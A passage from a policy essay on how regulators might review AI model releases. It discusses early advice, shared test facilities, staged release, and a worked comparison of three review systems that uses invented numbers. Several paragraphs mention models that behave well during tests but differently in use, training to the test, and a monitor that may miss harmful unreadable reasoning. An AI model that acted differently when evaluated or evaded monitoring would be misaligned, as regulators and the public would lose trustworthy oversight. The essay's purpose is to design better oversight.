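Regulators also need enough detail to judge a plan. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits of past and current FDA submissions that found a persistent lack of the technical information needed to evaluate a model's reliability and how it changes.

#### Give novel designs early advice and a route that creates a reference

Early advice could shorten the extra wait that Stern found for the first medical device of its kind. The Ada Lovelace Institute points to the FDA's pre-submissions, which let a developer get comments on its test plans several times before it applies.

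The developer of a model that reasons without readable text could use such meetings to agree on a substitute for reading its reasoning, such as a test with planted sabotage attempts. After a successful review, the regulator would publish the test method and recognize the model as a reference, as the FDA does when it grants a De Novo request. Later developers could use the method even if the first developer kept its model's parameters private.

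The pioneer would then pay to develop a test that its competitors could use cheaply. The regulator could reduce the pioneer's fee or pay part of the test's cost. It should also let competitors prove the same result by another method, so that the pioneer cannot propose a test that only its own product passes easily.

Officials may become reluctant to reject a product they have helped a company prepare for review. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that regulators of new technologies can depend too heavily on industry expertise, and it recommends consulting independent experts in uncertain cases. A regulator could also assign the final decision to staff who did not advise the company.

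#### Share test facilities

A public facility could make testing cheaper for small developers by spreading the cost of equipment and specialist staff over many models. As an invented example, if the facility cost $20 million a year and tested 100 models in that time, the average would be $200,000 per model, and the regulator could charge small companies less than that.

In a 2023 study, the Ada Lovelace Institute favors mandatory fees from AI developers to fund regulators and suggests giving outside evaluators access to government computers. It compares the resources needed with those of other safety regulators. At the time, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation had about £90 million and 700 staff.

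If everyone uses the same tests, however, a blind spot in those tests affects every model. Developers may also train their models to do well on the tests. The facility could keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, while independent evaluators try different methods. The facility could also become a bottleneck, so it would need to reserve time for small developers instead of selling its whole schedule to companies that release a new version every few weeks.

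### When tests miss an ability

The main objection to capability triggers is that a test can miss an ability the model has. Testers may use poor prompts, allow too little computing power or never think of the dangerous task. Carpenter and Ezell add that advanced models might learn to behave well during tests and differently in use. A rule that starts a review only after a test detects a change would then let the model be released without one.

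Even an accurate test may detect a jump in capability too late. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes a developer's commitment to reassess later versions when they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. By the time the developer notices a jump, it may be too large for the safeguards already prepared. Testing at regular points during training would detect jumps sooner, and would be useful even if review otherwise relied on measured change.

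Staged release can catch some problems that tests miss. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes releasing a model first to a small group, such as vetted researchers, or trying it in real but controlled conditions under a regulator's supervision. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 10,000 conversations. A test with 3,000 conversations has about a 74% chance of missing the problem. A limited release with 100,000 conversations would produce about ten cases, enough to reveal the problem if the developer could recognize them.

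Staged release works better for common uses than for rare, deliberate misuse. Most early users will never try to design a biological weapon, and a criminal who discovers that a model can help will not report it. Expert testers still have to look for such dangerous abilities before release. Someone could also steal a model before its release. Staged release also offers less protection for models with published parameters, because the developer cannot withdraw them if monitoring reveals a mistake.

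Regulators also need to make sure that monitoring happens, because drug makers' record on follow-up studies suggests that a promise to collect evidence later is weak protection. A regulator could instead divide the release into stages and permit each one only after receiving the data from the last. The FDA's system for high-risk software includes reviews of safety data every six to twelve months, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, but a model with millions of users would need much more frequent checks at first.

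Staged release would delay some safe products. The regulator can limit the delay by matching the stages to the uncertainty about each product. A recipe translator with no dangerous abilities could go on general sale immediately, while an agent that can operate company networks might be available for the first month only to a few customers who have agreed to close monitoring.

### Three applicants under three systems

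The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how the choice of system affects different developers. A conventional model scored 40 on a hacking test when it passed its last full review. Its developer has since released two updates after lighter reviews, with scores of 44 and 48. Three companies now apply to release models:

- A small firm has fine-tuned the fully reviewed model on legal advice, some of it subtly wrong. The hacking score is still 40, but the model refuses only 85% of harmful requests, down from 99%.
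- The incumbent that developed the conventional model has a more capable new version, which scores 52.
- A start-up has trained a model that reasons without readable text. It scores 35 on the standard hacking test, which limits the number of tokens a model may produce. If testers limit computing power instead, it scores 51.

Under predicate comparison, reviewers compare each model with the most similar one on the market and require a fuller review if its hacking score is at least 10 points higher. Under the pure capability threshold, they give a full hacking assessment to any model that scores at least 50. The combined system applies the six design rules, with a fixed baseline of 40 and the same 10-point limit. It lets a developer use a competitor's reviewed model as the baseline.

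A predicate comparison takes two weeks, and the standard hacking test and the behavior tests take one week each. A full hacking assessment takes six weeks, and a review without a predicate takes twenty.

| System | Applicant | Tests | Delay | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate comparison | Legal fine-tune | Comparison with the original on legal tasks | 2 weeks | Misses the weaker refusals |
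| Predicate comparison | New version | Comparison with the version that scored 48 | 2 weeks | Misses the 12-point rise since the last full review |
| Predicate comparison | Start-up's model | Review without a predicate | 20 weeks | Rejects or delays the model because its reasoning is unreadable |
| Capability threshold | Legal fine-tune | Standard hacking test | 1 week | Misses the weaker refusals |
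| Capability threshold | New version | Standard test and full hacking assessment | 7 weeks | Could miss a change in behavior |
| Capability threshold | Start-up's model | Standard hacking test | 1 week | Underestimates its hacking ability |
| Combined rules | Legal fine-tune | Hacking and behavior tests at a shared facility | 2 weeks, plus repair and a retest | Could reject a harmless change in refusals |
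| Combined rules | New version | Hacking and behavior tests, then full hacking assessment | 8 weeks, then 4 of limited release | Could delay a version that already has adequate safeguards |
| Combined rules | Start-up's model | The same tests, adapted to its design | 8 weeks, then 4 of limited release | Could miss harmful reasoning that the substitute monitor does not detect |

Predicate comparison favors the incumbent most. The incumbent's new version reaches customers 18 weeks before the start-up's model, although their true hacking scores are almost the same. The combined system removes that gap, but only because the start-up has used early advice to adapt the tests during development. If the start-up had waited until it applied to adapt them, the work would have added to its delay.

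The start-up gets the fastest route under the capability threshold, but for the wrong reason. Its model avoids a full assessment because the standard test does not suit it. The legal fine-tune also gets through review in a week, because nobody has tested whether it still refuses harmful requests.

Under the combined rules, the small firm would learn about that problem before its customers did. It could remove the bad legal advice, retrain the model and test its behavior again. If the firm expected to add new court decisions every month, it could ask for a change plan that allowed each update if the updated model refused at least 98% of harmful requests in a new test set. The register would record which model the firm had fine-tuned, so the regulator could contact the firm if someone later found a flaw in the original.

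Under some assumptions, the capability threshold works better than the combined system. Suppose the start-up's model scored 35 however testers measured it, and was otherwise safe. The capability threshold would have given the right answer in one week. The combined system would have taken two weeks for the hacking and behavior tests, and might still have required a limited release because nobody could read the model's reasoning. The extra time and expense are easier to justify the more often standard tests underestimate unfamiliar designs.
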